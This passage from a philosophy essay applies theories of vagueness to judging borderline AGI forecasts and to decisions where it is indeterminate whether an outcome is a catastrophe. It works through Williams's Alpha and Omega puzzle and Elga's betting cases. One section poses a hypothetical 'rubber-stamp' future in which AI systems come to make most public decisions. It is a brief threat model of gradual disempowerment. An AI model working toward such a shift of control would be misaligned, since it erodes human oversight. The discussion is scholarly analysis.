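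Much of this argument has little to do with vagueness. Huang and Marcus may mean different things by "AGI", and Knoop wanted more evidence. So suppose that in 2023 a forecaster predicted, "There will be an AGI by the end of 2026," and that she and her critic both accept the definition in OpenAI's charter. On 31 December 2026 the best system is System B, which completes 168 of the 240 freelance projects, and both have seen every test result. The forecaster says she was right, and the critic says she was wrong.

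These remarks are treated here as claims about whether the predicted event happened, although she might instead mean that her reasons were good, and he might mean that she was overconfident.

### Know it, get it right, or have good reason

Philosophers disagree about what a person may flatly state. In 1996 Timothy Williamson, the epistemicist, defended the rule that you should assert only what you know. One argument for it is that hearers can ask "How do you know?" even when nobody has mentioned knowledge. Another is that the rule explains why it seems wrong to say flatly that you have lost a lottery before the organisers announce the winner, even if you hold only one ticket in a million. You have almost certainly lost, but you don't know that you have.

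Matthew Weiner objected in 2005 that predictions don't fit the rule. An experienced naval captain may tell his officers that the French will wait until nightfall to attack, although everyone realises he has only a hunch. Weiner proposed that you should assert only what is true. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey proposed a third rule, that you should assert only what you have good reason to believe. Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it to her pupils because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't know what she tells them, since she doesn't believe it, but she seems to do nothing wrong.

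If the forecaster and the critic may say only what they know, then under nearly every theory of vagueness neither may say whether a borderline event counts. An epistemicist thinks nobody can know the answer, and a supervaluationist thinks there isn't one to know. Most degree theorists will probably hold that you can't know something that is only 0.68 true. The theories support the same conclusion for different reasons, which is result (b).

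Suppose a forecaster says that her prediction of a borderline event was true, and a critic replies, "Your prediction was false." Suppose also that they may say only what is true. An epistemicist thinks that one of them has kept this rule and the other has broken it. A supervaluationist thinks that both have broken it, because the prediction was neither true nor false. She also thinks the critic could have kept the rule by saying "Your prediction wasn't true" instead. An epistemicist thinks the critic's two remarks are equivalent.

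A convergence theorist could answer that a careful epistemicist will still say nothing, since she can't tell which claim would keep the rule. But whether she stays silent depends on how much she minds breaking it. Suppose she values a true statement at +1, a statement that isn't true at −1 and silence at 0. If she gives System B a 68 percent chance of being an AGI, as the epistemicist on the contract panel did, saying "I was right" has an expected value of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so she says it. A supervaluationist with the same values thinks the statement isn't true, so she expects −1 and keeps quiet. The norm and the values are the same for both, so this is result (a).

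Under the third rule, an epistemicist who is 68 percent confident has some reason to believe she was right, though perhaps not enough to say so without qualification. If the best system had completed 195 projects, she would be 95 percent confident and might say "I was right" outright, unless the lottery case shows that odds alone are never a good enough reason. A supervaluationist who knows the case is borderline has no good reason to believe either claim, whether the system completes 168 projects or 195.

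| Theory | Say only what you know | Say only what is true | Say only what you have good reason to believe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism | Neither claim | One of them, but nobody can tell which | Perhaps "I was right", if 68 percent is enough |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither, if the speaker knows the case is borderline |
| Degree theory | Neither, if knowledge requires full truth | "I was right" is 0.68 true and "you were wrong" is 0.32 true | Depends on how much truth is enough |
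| Shapiro's contextualism | Either, where the audience accepts it | Either, where the audience accepts it | Either, where the audience accepts it |

The third rule also makes the most allowance for people who haven't seen every test result. In September 2026 Brockman had used Astra for longer than Marcus had, and Marcus complained that sceptics got no advance look. Each could have had good reason for his opinion, even if one turned out mistaken. The forecaster and the critic share all their evidence, so they can't justify their disagreement that way.

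### Wright's case for allowing either verdict

Wright would let both of them answer. He rejects epistemicism and truth-value gaps, and he refuses to accept what he calls Verdict Exclusion, the claim that nobody who answers "yes" or "no" in a borderline case can be expressing knowledge. Schiffer and most other theorists accept this claim, and the first column of the table depends on it.

One of Wright's arguments comes from the way people talk. If something is between red and orange, you can call it either without anyone questioning your eyesight or your English. But if we knew that such answers could never be knowledge, our habit of giving them would be a sort of "cognitive incontinence". Wright finds it hard to believe that the best theory of vague words would make ordinary speakers so irrational.

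His other argument assumes that if a man is bald, somebody in a good position to look can know it, and that if he isn't bald, somebody in a good position to look can know that too. Suppose we know that a certain man is a borderline case and that nobody can know either way. Since nobody can know that he is bald, he isn't bald. Since nobody can know that he isn't bald, it is not the case that he isn't bald. These conclusions contradict each other, so we have to give up either Verdict Exclusion or the assumption.

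This second argument is probably weaker for AGI than for baldness. Wright restricts it to words like "red" and "heap", which people apply by looking, and he concedes that it may fail for others. Nobody recognises an AGI at a glance, and it isn't absurd that a system could be one without anyone being able to establish that it is.

Sven Rosenkranz argued that Wright's position defeats itself. Wright wants to say that, for all anybody knows, the forecaster may know that System B is an AGI, or the critic may know that it isn't. But anyone who knew that System B was an AGI could work out that the critic doesn't know the opposite, because nobody can know a falsehood. So if nobody knows that the critic lacks knowledge, nobody knows that System B is an AGI. The same reasoning about the forecaster shows that nobody knows that it isn't. The result is Verdict Exclusion, which Wright refused to accept.

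Wright replies that knowing something differs from being in a position to claim that you know it. Suppose you carefully count a large bag of marbles, and a friend keeps reminding you that careful people miscount. If you admit that you could be wrong, you give up the right to claim that you know the number. But you haven't admitted that you don't know it, and if your count was correct, you may well know it. If Wright is right, Rosenkranz's argument shows only that neither the forecaster nor the critic is in a position to claim knowledge.

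On this view the forecaster may say "I'd call that an AGI, so I think I was right", and the critic may say the opposite, but neither may add "and I know it". Whether they may drop "I think" depends on how we understand Williamson's rule that we should assert only what we know. Some of its defenders think that stating something flatly amounts to claiming to know it, in which case both must keep "I think". If a flat statement only has to express knowledge, one of them might drop "I think" and still follow the rule, without being able to show it. Wright relies heavily on the difference between knowing something and being in a position to claim to know it, and he admits that he doesn't defend it in this paper.

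Wright also describes a man called Hugh, who sorts borderline cases much as other people do, but always with complete conviction. When Hugh changes his mind, he says that his earlier view was "completely wrong". Wright thinks that Hugh understands vague words perfectly well. So a commentator who announces without hedging that AGI is here, or that it obviously isn't, doesn't show that he misunderstands the term, though he may still be claiming more than he is entitled to.

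### Shapiro, MacFarlane and the date of the standard

On Shapiro's contextualism, the forecaster's verdict on System B is more than an opinion, because her audience's acceptance makes it correct in that conversation. Her critic can tell his own readers the opposite and also be correct. If the two debate in public, neither accepts the other's verdict, so neither verdict becomes part of what they jointly take for granted.

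Shapiro adds that people in one conversation may not call one system an AGI and deny that another, hardly different, is one. If the forecaster's audience accepts System B at 168 projects, it has to accept a system at 167 too, and someone could lead it further down the series until it refuses to go on and takes back some of its earlier judgments. Brockman wrote in September that the AGI era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as Business Today reported. That is close to how Shapiro would expect people to talk about neighbouring cases, but talking this way would also let forecasters who had named slightly different dates all claim to have been right.

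John MacFarlane, a philosopher at Berkeley, raises a different problem, about old claims. In his 2014 book *Assessment Sensitivity* he argues that for some words, such as "tasty", a claim's truth depends on the standards of the person judging it, not the person who made it. On this view, a man who said as a child that fish sticks are tasty, and who now dislikes them, should take it back if asked. But he broke no rule when he said it, because it was true by his standards at the time.

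MacFarlane worked this out mainly for claims about taste, knowledge, possibility and the future, so applying it to "AGI" is an extension. Suppose the standard for "AGI" rises between 2023 and 2026 from 150 projects to 190, as in the example of the bet. On ordinary contextualism, the 2023 standard still applies to the forecaster's words, so she was right. On a view like MacFarlane's, she has to judge her prediction by the 2026 standard and should withdraw it, although it was proper to make. If people relax the standard again by 2030, she can reinstate it.

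Forrester's complaint about moving goalposts amounts to an objection to judging in this way. The meaning of "AGI" may also have changed, not only the standards for applying it. According to the subtitle of Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, "artificial general intelligence" was once a term in technical papers, but its meaning has slipped. If a word changes its meaning, even MacFarlane would read an old sentence with its old meaning. A medieval writer who called a boy a "girl" made no mistake, because the word then meant a child of either sex. So the critic needs to know whether people have redefined AGI or have only become harder to impress, and that may be unclear.

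MacFarlane later suggested that being unsure whether to call a borderline thing "large" is a kind of indecision about where to draw the line. *Vagueness as Indecision* (Williams 2016) examines this idea, on which the uncertainty is practical uncertainty about whether to *treat* the thing as large. If that is right for "AGI", the forecaster and the critic disagree less about what happened than about which policy to adopt, and her "I was right" expresses her decision to count System B as an AGI. It is hard to say what knowing such a thing would involve, so the critic would do better to ask what she intends to do about System B than how she knows.

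### How people describe borderline cases

In 1999 Nicolao Bonini, Daniel Osherson, Riccardo Viale and Williamson published studies of how Italian students use vague words. They asked one group for the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and another group for the greatest height at which it is false. The first group's answers averaged about 178 centimetres and the second group's about 175. They found similar gaps for other vague words.

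The students left a gap of three centimetres between the heights at which they said "tall" is true and those at which they said it is false. They also left gaps when asked about exact terms whose limits they could only guess, so the gap for "tall" need not mean that the word is neither true nor false of the heights in between. Someone who would rather leave out a case than say something false will give a high figure for the lowest height at which "tall" is true and a low figure for the greatest height at which it is false. The researchers concluded that people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary but are unsure where it lies. This supports a claim about how the students think, but it doesn't show that "tall" has a sharp boundary, since people could easily be wrong about their own words.

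Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier (2011) showed 76 people a drawing of five men of different heights. For each man, the participants marked four sentences as true, false or "can't tell". The man in the middle of the range was 5 feet 11 inches tall:

| Sentence about the 5'11" man | True | False | Can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is tall | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| He is not tall | 25% | 67% | 8% |
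| He is tall and not tall | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 54% | 42% | 4% |

In the same year David Ripley published an experiment with 149 American students. He showed them seven pictures of a circle and a square, each with the circle at a different distance from the square, and gave each student one kind of sentence to rate from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Some sentences said that the circle both is and isn't near the square, and others that it neither is nor isn't. Average agreement was low for the closest and farthest circles and rose to about 4 in between. Roughly half of the students individually showed this rise and fall.

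Taken at face value, these answers count against supervaluationism and epistemicism, because on both theories "tall and not tall" is false of everyone. So is "neither tall nor not tall", which in classical logic is equivalent to the same contradiction. Epistemicists might also have expected more people to choose "can't tell". Under the Łukasiewicz rules both sentences can be half true, which fits Ripley's average of about 4 on a scale whose midpoint is 4. But the rules predict that each person half agrees, and an average of 4 can also come from some people agreeing strongly and others not at all.

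Alxatib and Pelletier's results pose another problem for those rules. For a man of 5'11", more people accepted "tall and not tall" (45 percent) than "not tall" (25 percent), although a statement joined by "and" can't be truer than either of its parts. They argue that people hear a bare "he is not tall" as "he is clearly not tall" and reject it, but hear both parts of "tall and not tall" more loosely because the strict reading would make no sense there. A contextualist could say instead that the standard for "tall" shifts in the middle of the sentence.

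So people may accept "both" without believing a contradiction. They may mean that he is tall in one way and not in another, though this is less likely for height and distance, which vary along a single scale, than for AGI. Or they may be expressing hesitation. A supervaluationist can accept any of these explanations and keep her logic. Judging by the experiments, if the forecaster says "I was right and I wasn't", a lot of her audience will probably think that sounds about right, and a similar number will think she has contradicted herself.

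### What she could say instead

If the forecaster calls the outcome a borderline case, she is claiming that System B has that status. Wright doubts that any system in a series like this is *clearly* borderline, since someone who says "yes" or "no" about it has made no mistake. It is safer to report the facts and the reactions: "The best system completes 168 of the 240 projects, and people who have seen all the results disagree about whether to call it an AGI." She can know this on any theory of vagueness and under any of the three rules. But it leaves out her own verdict, and a reader who wants to know whether to trust her next forecast will find it evasive.

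She could state the standard along with her verdict, for instance "By the test Fridman proposed to Huang in March 2026, no." This is a good choice if the test is exact enough to have an answer and she named it when she made the forecast. If she picks the test afterwards, she can probably find one that makes her right. Either way, she hasn't said whether there is an AGI in the sense most people care about.

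Wright's view suggests that a forecaster could say, "I'd call it an AGI, but I wouldn't say you've made a mistake if you don't." Any theorist can allow this, because she is reporting how she is inclined to use the word and declining to accuse anyone. Her critic learns how she uses "AGI" but hardly anything about her skill as a forecaster. Mollick's "almost" is similar but shorter, and it commits him to a bit more, because something that is almost an AGI is presumably not one.

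The forecaster can say more by putting a limit on the size of her error. Suppose the best system has been completing five more projects every month. At that pace, it will complete more than 200 by July 2027, which is clearly enough for an AGI wherever the line falls. She can say, "If progress continues at this pace, my deadline was at most seven months too early." An epistemicist can accept this without knowing the hidden minimum, and a supervaluationist can accept it because it holds on every precisification. She can also point out that she came much closer than somebody who said 2050. The critic can reply that she is still relying on another forecast, and on his agreement that 200 projects are enough.

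## Deciding when it is indeterminate whether an outcome is a catastrophe

A forecaster who faces a borderline event can report the facts without judging whether it is a catastrophe, but someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing the event has to choose. She also has no settlement rule to rely on. Two bettors can agree that a ticket on AGI will pay 50 cents if the system is a borderline case, but no agreement determines how bad a borderline catastrophe will be for the people who live through it.

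Robert Williams has a puzzle that isolates this problem. It concerns the survival of one man instead of a whole society, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Alpha and Omega

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) sets up the puzzle with a machine called the Cabinet, borrowed from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha steps in, and somebody called Omega steps out. The machine might erase some of Alpha's childhood memories and plans and keep others, so that Omega is neither clearly Alpha nor clearly somebody else. Alpha knows everything the machine will do to him, and no further inquiry would settle whether he will survive.

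Just before Alpha steps in, a broker offers him a deal in which Omega will receive thousands if Alpha invests about $100 now. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He would invest if he were sure that he would be Omega, and would spend the money on a party if he were sure that he wouldn't.

Williams gives −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet, +100 to any years he has after it, +100 to the riches and +10 to the party:

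| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the machine is merely risky, and that Alpha clearly survives with probability *p* and otherwise clearly dies. Investing is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. Refusing is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 90. Investing is better whenever *p* is above 0.1, because Alpha gives up a party worth 10 for a chance of riches worth 100.

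An epistemicist treats the real Cabinet in the same way. She thinks there is a hidden fact about whether Alpha is Omega, so Alpha should invest if he gives a probability above 0.1 to being Omega. A degree theorist can weight each column by its degree of truth, and Alpha should then invest if "Alpha is Omega" is true to a degree above 0.1. The two theorists give the same advice unless the probability and the degree of truth fall on opposite sides of 0.1.

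A supervaluationist who believes in truth-value gaps has more trouble. On Field's proposal about credence, she gives no credence to "Alpha is Omega" and none to "Alpha is not Omega". If she multiplies the columns by those credences, both acts come out at zero, so she needs another rule. If she counts a benefit only when it is true that Alpha will receive it, the later years and the riches drop out. Investing is then worth −100 and refusing −90, so Alpha should refuse however much the broker offers Omega. If she counts a benefit unless it is true that somebody else will receive it, investing is worth +100 and refusing +10, so he should invest. Refusing seems the more natural advice from someone who thinks the identity isn't true, but she could accept the gap and use either rule.

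### Why Williams lets Alpha do either

Williams keeps the precisifications of supervaluationism but prefers to do without truth-value gaps. In the version Williams defends in *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (2011), every sentence is true or false and one precisification is the right one, but it is unsettled which. This sounds like epistemicism, but an epistemicist thinks Alpha is ignorant of something, while Williams thinks the facts don't settle the matter.

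Williams holds that Alpha may do whatever is best on at least one precisification. Investing is best on those on which he is Omega, and refusing is best on the others, so he may do either. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a probability proportional to the precisifications on which it is best. If the owners of the Cabinet kept wiping his memory and repeating the offer, he would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse.

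Williams reaches this view by elimination. He assumes that Alpha should take a selfish interest in Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha should always refuse, however large the prize, then he should take no such interest, so he isn't Omega. If he should always invest, the same reasoning implies that he is Omega. But whether he is Omega was supposed to be unclear. Alpha could instead invest only when the prize is large enough, as the calculation with *p* recommends. Williams thinks this policy makes sense only for an epistemicist or a degree theorist, so anyone who rejects both theories is left with the arbitrary choice.

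A believer in gaps can resist the first step. She can say that Alpha should care about Omega if and only if it is *true* that Alpha is Omega, in which case Alpha should always refuse, even though the identity remains borderline. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, allows for such rules and illustrates them with a bowerbird that values only blue objects and can add either one blue object or two borderline blue ones to its collection. If it counts an object only when it is true that the object is blue, it should add the single blue one. If it adds up degrees of truth, it should choose two objects that are blue to degree 0.6, which are worth 1.2 together, over the blue one, but not two at degree 0.4, which are worth only 0.8. The argument by elimination therefore works only on someone who has already rejected gaps and degrees, and Williams offers it as a motivation for his view, not a proof.

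### Choices that bind later ones

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half his money, enough for a mediocre party worth 5. Cancelling gives him +5 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. Keeping the contract gives him +100 if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't. So cancelling is best on the precisifications on which he isn't Omega.

If Alpha could choose afresh each time, he might invest and then cancel, ending up with +5 or −95. Refusing at the start would have given him +10 or −90, so he would be 5 worse off whether or not he is Omega. Williams therefore makes the earlier choice binding. Once Alpha has invested, he disregards the precisifications on which investing was a mistake. On all the others, he should keep the contract.

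Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, had raised a similar difficulty for people whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, was concerned with thin evidence and not with vagueness. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste, many people would want to answer with a range, such as 10 to 80 percent. Now suppose that somebody with that range for a claim H is offered two bets, one straight after the other, and knows all this in advance:

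- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Accepting both bets gains her $5 for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Anybody with a single credence would accept at least one, because Bet A is worth taking below 60 percent and Bet B above 40 percent. But at 80 percent, the top of her range, Bet A loses money on average, and at 10 percent, the bottom, Bet B does. If her range makes each bet optional, she may refuse both. She could avoid this by always using the middle of her range, 45 percent, but then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga finds it odd that evidence too thin to determine an exact credence should determine an exact price.

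Under Williams's binding rule, an agent who refuses Bet A strikes off every credence below 60 percent, and all the remaining ones favour Bet B. Elga objects that she then changes her opinions without any new evidence. Williams replies that striking off credences may be a kind of bookkeeping that keeps her actions consistent and leaves her opinions alone. Or she may really be making up her mind, which he calls "mind-making" and finds attractive but controversial.

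The philosopher Sarah Moss compares Elga's case to a moral dilemma. On her account, somebody with a range of credences acts on a precise credence that she identifies with, and the range doesn't determine which one. She can therefore change her mind between the bets and refuse both without being irrational, just as somebody torn between two duties may choose one and later favor the other. Elga stipulates that his bettor's opinion of H doesn't change, so he and Moss may partly be describing different people.

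Susanna Rinard applies supervaluationism to the word "permissible". *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* holds that an act is definitely wrong if it is wrong on every credence in the range. If it is wrong on only some of them, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. It is indeterminate whether refusing Bet A is permissible, and the same is true of Bet B, but refusing both is wrong on every credence. This gives the right answer about the pair without making any choice binding. But if Alpha asks whether he may invest, Rinard answers that this is indeterminate, and Williams objects that such an answer leaves the agent as undecided as before.

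Elga also gave Williams a harder case in comments on a draft. The broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars, worth 1, to wait five minutes and choose then. Alpha knows he will choose at random, say with even chances. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he isn't Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, less than the −90 he would get by refusing now. So Alpha is not permitted to wait, although waiting keeps all his options open and pays him money.

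Williams agrees that this would be unacceptable. On his mind-making view, Alpha should assume that he will act rationally in five minutes. On the precisifications that make him Omega, he is then certain to invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others he is certain to refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on every precisification. But this requires Alpha to be certain, on each one, of a choice whose chance he knows to be 50 percent. Williams also has a less demanding reply, on which Alpha judges each step by whether it belongs to a good overall plan. On either reply, Alpha may choose arbitrarily but still may not decide by tossing a coin, because tossing a coin again scores 56 and −94. Williams finds this bias towards making one's own decisions "both intriguing and puzzling".

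### A borderline disempowerment

Now replace Alpha with a government. It expects that unless it acts, AI systems will make most of the country's decisions within twenty years. People will still vote, ministers will sign laws and boards will approve budgets, but they will nearly always accept what the systems propose, and few of them could work out an alternative. This rubber-stamp future is a borderline case of disempowerment, because people keep the legal power to overrule the machines but hardly ever use it. Suppose that nothing else about this future is in doubt.

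For $100 billion, the government can prevent it by training enough officials, judges and managers to do the work themselves. The government would pay up to $1 trillion to avoid a clear case of disempowerment, and for the moment it cares about nothing else. Its losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | The rubber-stamp future is disempowerment | It is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for the programme | 100 | 100 |
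| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 |

The programme is worth buying if the government gives "this is disempowerment" a probability above 0.1, the same threshold as Alpha's. An epistemicist who thinks the sentence is 40 percent likely to be true expects to lose $400 billion by doing nothing, so she pays. A degree theorist who thinks the sentence is true to degree 0.4, and counts the loss in proportion, also pays. A supervaluationist who counts a loss only if the sentence is true counts no loss here, so she doesn't pay.

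On Williams's view, the government may pay or not pay, but it must then stick to its decision. If it pays and a company later offers it $50 billion to close the training centres, it is not permitted to accept. Accepting would leave it $50 billion poorer overall, and it would get the rubber-stamp future anyway.

Contextualists give different answers. On Fara's theory, the boundary of "disempowerment" depends on the government's purposes. This future may count as disempowerment if the government wants to know who would run the hospitals when the systems fail, but may not if it wants to know whether elections still decide who holds office. Shapiro's version is the closest to Williams's view, as Williams notes, because on both a verdict about one borderline case limits later verdicts.

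The theories disagree more sharply if there is a cheaper programme. Suppose it costs $20 billion and has an 85 percent chance of preventing the rubber-stamp future. The epistemicist's expected loss is 20 + 0.15 × 400, or $80 billion, so she prefers it to the full programme, as does the degree theorist. On Williams's view, if this future is disempowerment, the cheaper programme has an expected loss of $170 billion, compared with $100 billion for the full programme. If it isn't disempowerment, the cheaper programme loses $20 billion, and doing nothing loses nothing. The cheaper programme isn't best on any precisification, so on his view it is the only one of the three options that the government may not choose.

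| Theory, with the rule added to it | Without the cheap programme | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemicism, probability 0.4 | Full programme | Cheap programme |
| Degree theory, degree 0.4, losses in proportion | Full programme | Cheap programme |
| Truth-value gaps, counting only true losses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Williams's view | Full programme or nothing | Full programme or nothing |

Ruling out the middle course would be a mistake if the government were merely ignorant. Williams discusses an example in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves everybody, blocking the other drowns everybody, and doing nothing drowns one miner. Blocking the miners' shaft would be better than doing nothing, but doing nothing is the responsible choice for somebody who doesn't know which shaft they are in.

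Williams thinks vagueness differs from ignorance because there is nothing left to find out. He imagines doctors whose patient is a borderline case of being alive. An expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, no treatment is best if he is dead, and a cheap, less effective treatment is second best either way. Doctors who didn't know whether the patient was alive might sensibly choose the cheap treatment, but on Williams's view doctors with a borderline patient must treat him fully or not at all. Anyone who thinks the cheap treatment is still reasonable in the borderline case has a reason to prefer epistemicism or a degree theory.

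Governments usually face ignorance and vagueness together, which weakens the ban on compromise. Suppose that without a programme there is a 30 percent chance of clear disempowerment and a 70 percent chance of the rubber-stamp future. On the precisifications that don't count the rubber-stamp future as disempowerment, doing nothing has an expected loss of $300 billion. The full programme still loses $100 billion, while the cheap one loses $20 billion plus 15 percent of the $300 billion, or $65 billion in total. The cheap programme is therefore best on those precisifications, so even on Williams's view the government may choose it.

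### Counting lost choices instead

A convergence theorist can reply that the government should never have made a trillion dollars depend on whether the word "catastrophe" applies. An accident that kills 49 people is not much less bad than one that kills 51, even if only the second is a catastrophe under the statute. We should judge an accident by how many people die and the rubber-stamp future by how many choices people lose.

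Suppose the country makes 1,000 important public decisions a year, and the government would pay $1 billion to keep each of them in human hands. Losing all of them would again cost $1 trillion. In the rubber-stamp future, machines clearly make 600 of these decisions and people clearly make 100. In the other 300, somebody signs a machine's proposal after reading it quickly. Whether a person made those 300 decisions is vague too, so the loss ranges from $600 billion to $900 billion, depending on the precisification.

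The indeterminacy no longer affects the government's decision. The full programme costs $100 billion, while the cheap one costs $20 billion plus 15 percent of the loss, a total of between $110 billion and $155 billion. The full programme is therefore best on every precisification, so an epistemicist, a degree theorist, a supervaluationist and Williams would all choose it, which is result (c).

The reply therefore works even if the underlying facts are inexact, as long as the price of acting falls outside the range that vagueness leaves open. If the full programme were the only option and cost $700 billion, the disagreement would return. Somebody who counts only the 600 decisions that people have truly lost wouldn't pay, while an epistemicist who expects that they have lost 750 would. But the range now runs from 600 to 900 instead of from 0 to 1,000, so fewer prices fall inside it.

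A bolder version of the reply is that the basic moral principles contain no vague words. Williams calls the exact language needed to state them "moralese", and he doubts that it exists. Even a theory on which only pleasure matters would need every outcome to contain an exact number of units of pleasure. Whether someone has died can also be borderline, as with the patient on life support, but one borderline case makes little difference to the death toll of a large accident.

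### When people care about the vague thing itself

Alpha can't use this reply as it stands, because he wants to be the person who wakes up tomorrow, not just for that person to have most of his memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this is a mistake. He thought that psychological connections such as memories and intentions, which come in degrees, matter rather than identity. If Alpha accepted this, he could care about Omega's riches in proportion to how much of his mind remains, and it wouldn't matter to him whether Omega was Alpha. Williams assumes that Parfit is wrong, at least for the sake of the puzzle.

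One way to find out what somebody cares about is to suppose that epistemicism is true and that an oracle reveals the boundary. The government learns that people are disempowered if machines make 731 of the 1,000 decisions but not if they make 730. It would almost certainly not try much harder to keep the 731st decision from the machines than the 730th, which suggests that it cares about the choices themselves and not whether the word "disempowered" applies. By contrast, if Alpha learns that he survives with the dial on the Cabinet at 57 but not at 58, he has every reason to insist on 57, unless he agrees with Parfit.

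Control may be more like survival than it seems when we only count decisions. A servant whose master lets him do whatever he likes makes as many choices as a free man, but he seems to lack something, because the master could stop him at any time. Somebody who minds the rubber-stamp future for a similar reason wants people to be in charge, and a count of decisions won't satisfy her. She could look at other facts, such as whether people could switch the systems off, how long that would take and how many patients would die in the meantime.

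She would then have to weigh these facts against one another, and Williams thinks the weights are often unsettled. In one of his examples, you can take a bag of donated goods to a charity for the homeless or to an arts charity. You may know exactly how much good each would do with the money, but there may be no fact about how much art is worth one night off the street. The vagueness would then be in the weights instead of the word "disempowerment", and the theories could disagree about the weights.

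The vagueness of "humanity" raises Alpha's problem on a larger scale. Suppose our descendants alter themselves so much that they are borderline cases of human beings. Whether they count as human doesn't matter to someone who only wants whoever lives in the future to be happy and free. But someone who wants humanity to continue, and wouldn't be consoled by a thriving successor, stands to these descendants roughly as Alpha stands to Omega. Her decision about whether to save for them is a version of Alpha's decision about the broker's offer.

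### Rules about catastrophe

Even somebody who cares only about deaths and lost choices may have to follow a rule that uses the vague word "catastrophe". Williams points out that a moral code written in exact language could still tell people to keep their promises, and would then be vague wherever those promises were, as with a promise not to work at the weekend or to install a water pipe safely. If an AI company has promised not to release any model that would cause a catastrophe, it can't decide afterwards to count deaths instead.

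Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A model has a 0.6 percent chance of causing a clear catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of causing a borderline one. An epistemicist who thinks half of such borderline cases are catastrophes puts the total at 1.1 percent and forbids the release. A degree theorist who thinks it is half true that a borderline case is a catastrophe does the same. A supervaluationist who counts only clear catastrophes gets 0.6 percent and allows the release.

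On Williams's view, the chance is either 0.6 percent or 1.6 percent and it is indeterminate which, so the regulator may decide either way. His example is a coloured patch in a bag that is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline red. He thinks your credence that it is red should be 1 or 0.5, and that 0.75 is definitely wrong. Alpha's puzzle therefore also arises for the rule, which is result (a), even if the regulator cares only about deaths.

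The regulator can add that a borderline catastrophe counts as a catastrophe. The chance is then 1.6 percent on every theory, and nobody may release the model, though somebody still has to decide where the borderline cases begin. Or the regulator can replace "catastrophe" with a number of deaths. That removes most of the vagueness, but the rule would no longer cover the rubber-stamp future, because nobody has to die in it.
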